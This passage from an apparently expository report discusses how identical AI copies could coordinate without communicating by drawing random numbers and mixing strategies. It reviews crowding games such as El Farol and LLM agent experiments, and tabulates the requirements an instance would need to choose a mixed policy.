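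Random numbers can help copies coordinate better if the copies can share them. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) trained small decision policies, not language models, on a game where two identical players must choose opposite actions. The standard methods succeeded about half the time, as two fair coins would. Success rose to 100% when the players each drew a random number, shared it, and used the ranking of the numbers to determine who took which action. The ten copies in the server example could likewise let the copy with the lowest number act, but this requires communication, which the example rules out.

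Other experiments use crowding games such as the El Farol bar problem, in which each person decides whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if it is not too full. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes the minority game as the version in which the bar holds half the group, so the people who make the less common choice win. Large groups can do well in these games by mixing. If 100 copies each go with probability 60%, attendance averages 60 and usually stays within about 10 of that, whereas all 100 go if each copy always picks the more likely option.

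The available tests of this problem do not use silent, identical copies. The agents in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) could communicate and formed groups. According to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), that study had 20 agents, and attendance fluctuated slightly above the bar's capacity. In *LoopBench* (2025), agents in a ring try to choose a different color from their neighbors, but they can see earlier choices and keep notes, so they can correct collisions over several rounds.

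### What an instance would need

To choose a mixed policy on behalf of all copies, an instance needs five things. The table lists them with the closest tests.

| Requirement | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| The right distribution | Models often work out the correct mix in other tasks, but no experiment here asks for the best rate for *n* copies |
| Faithful execution | Most models fail without help, and all six of Foster's models succeed with a randomizer when the prompt states the probabilities |
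| Independent draws | Separate calls with fresh seeds provide them, but a fixed seed can make copies draw alike |
| Knowledge of its own real frequencies | No direct test |
| Grounds to expect the others to reason alike | Sinishaw and colleagues told models that the other player was the same model, but did not test whether this led them to mix |

The right distribution depends on how many copies there are, which each copy may not know. Getting the number wrong has a limited effect. If each copy assumes a group of ten and therefore acts 10% of the time, the success rate is 33% when there are actually five copies and 27% when there are 20.

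An instance needs an accurate estimate of its own frequencies because whether mixing is worthwhile can depend on them. Suppose the larger reward in the ten-robot game is 4. If the robots mix at the correct 10%, the average reward is 1.55, which beats the safe reward of 1. If they aim for 10% but choose *b* only 2% of the time, the average reward is 0.67, and they should take the safe action. A robot that relied on its stated 10% would wrongly choose to mix. Models' ability to predict their own choices, discussed earlier, therefore matters both for choosing the policy and for checking it afterwards.

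An instance can expect the other copies to reason as it does and still fail to predict what they will do. Yuan and colleagues tested prompts that told each agent to predict the other's next target. With the simplest of these prompts, the predictions were right more than 90% of the time when both agents had to choose the same target, but only about 30% of the time when they had to choose different ones. The predictions did not improve after the agents had seen each other's earlier choices. If the copies mix properly, an instance can know the others' probabilities but not their individual choices.

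No experiment here tests all five requirements together. Such a test would give the same prompt to copies that don't communicate, ask them to choose a shared mixed policy, and count how often the group succeeds. Group performance therefore has to be calculated from the errors measured in single instances, assuming that the copies draw independently and behave as they did in the tests.

Decision theories also differ on whether an instance should treat the other copies' choices as fixed, whatever it decides, or reason as if it were choosing for every copy that reasons in the same way.
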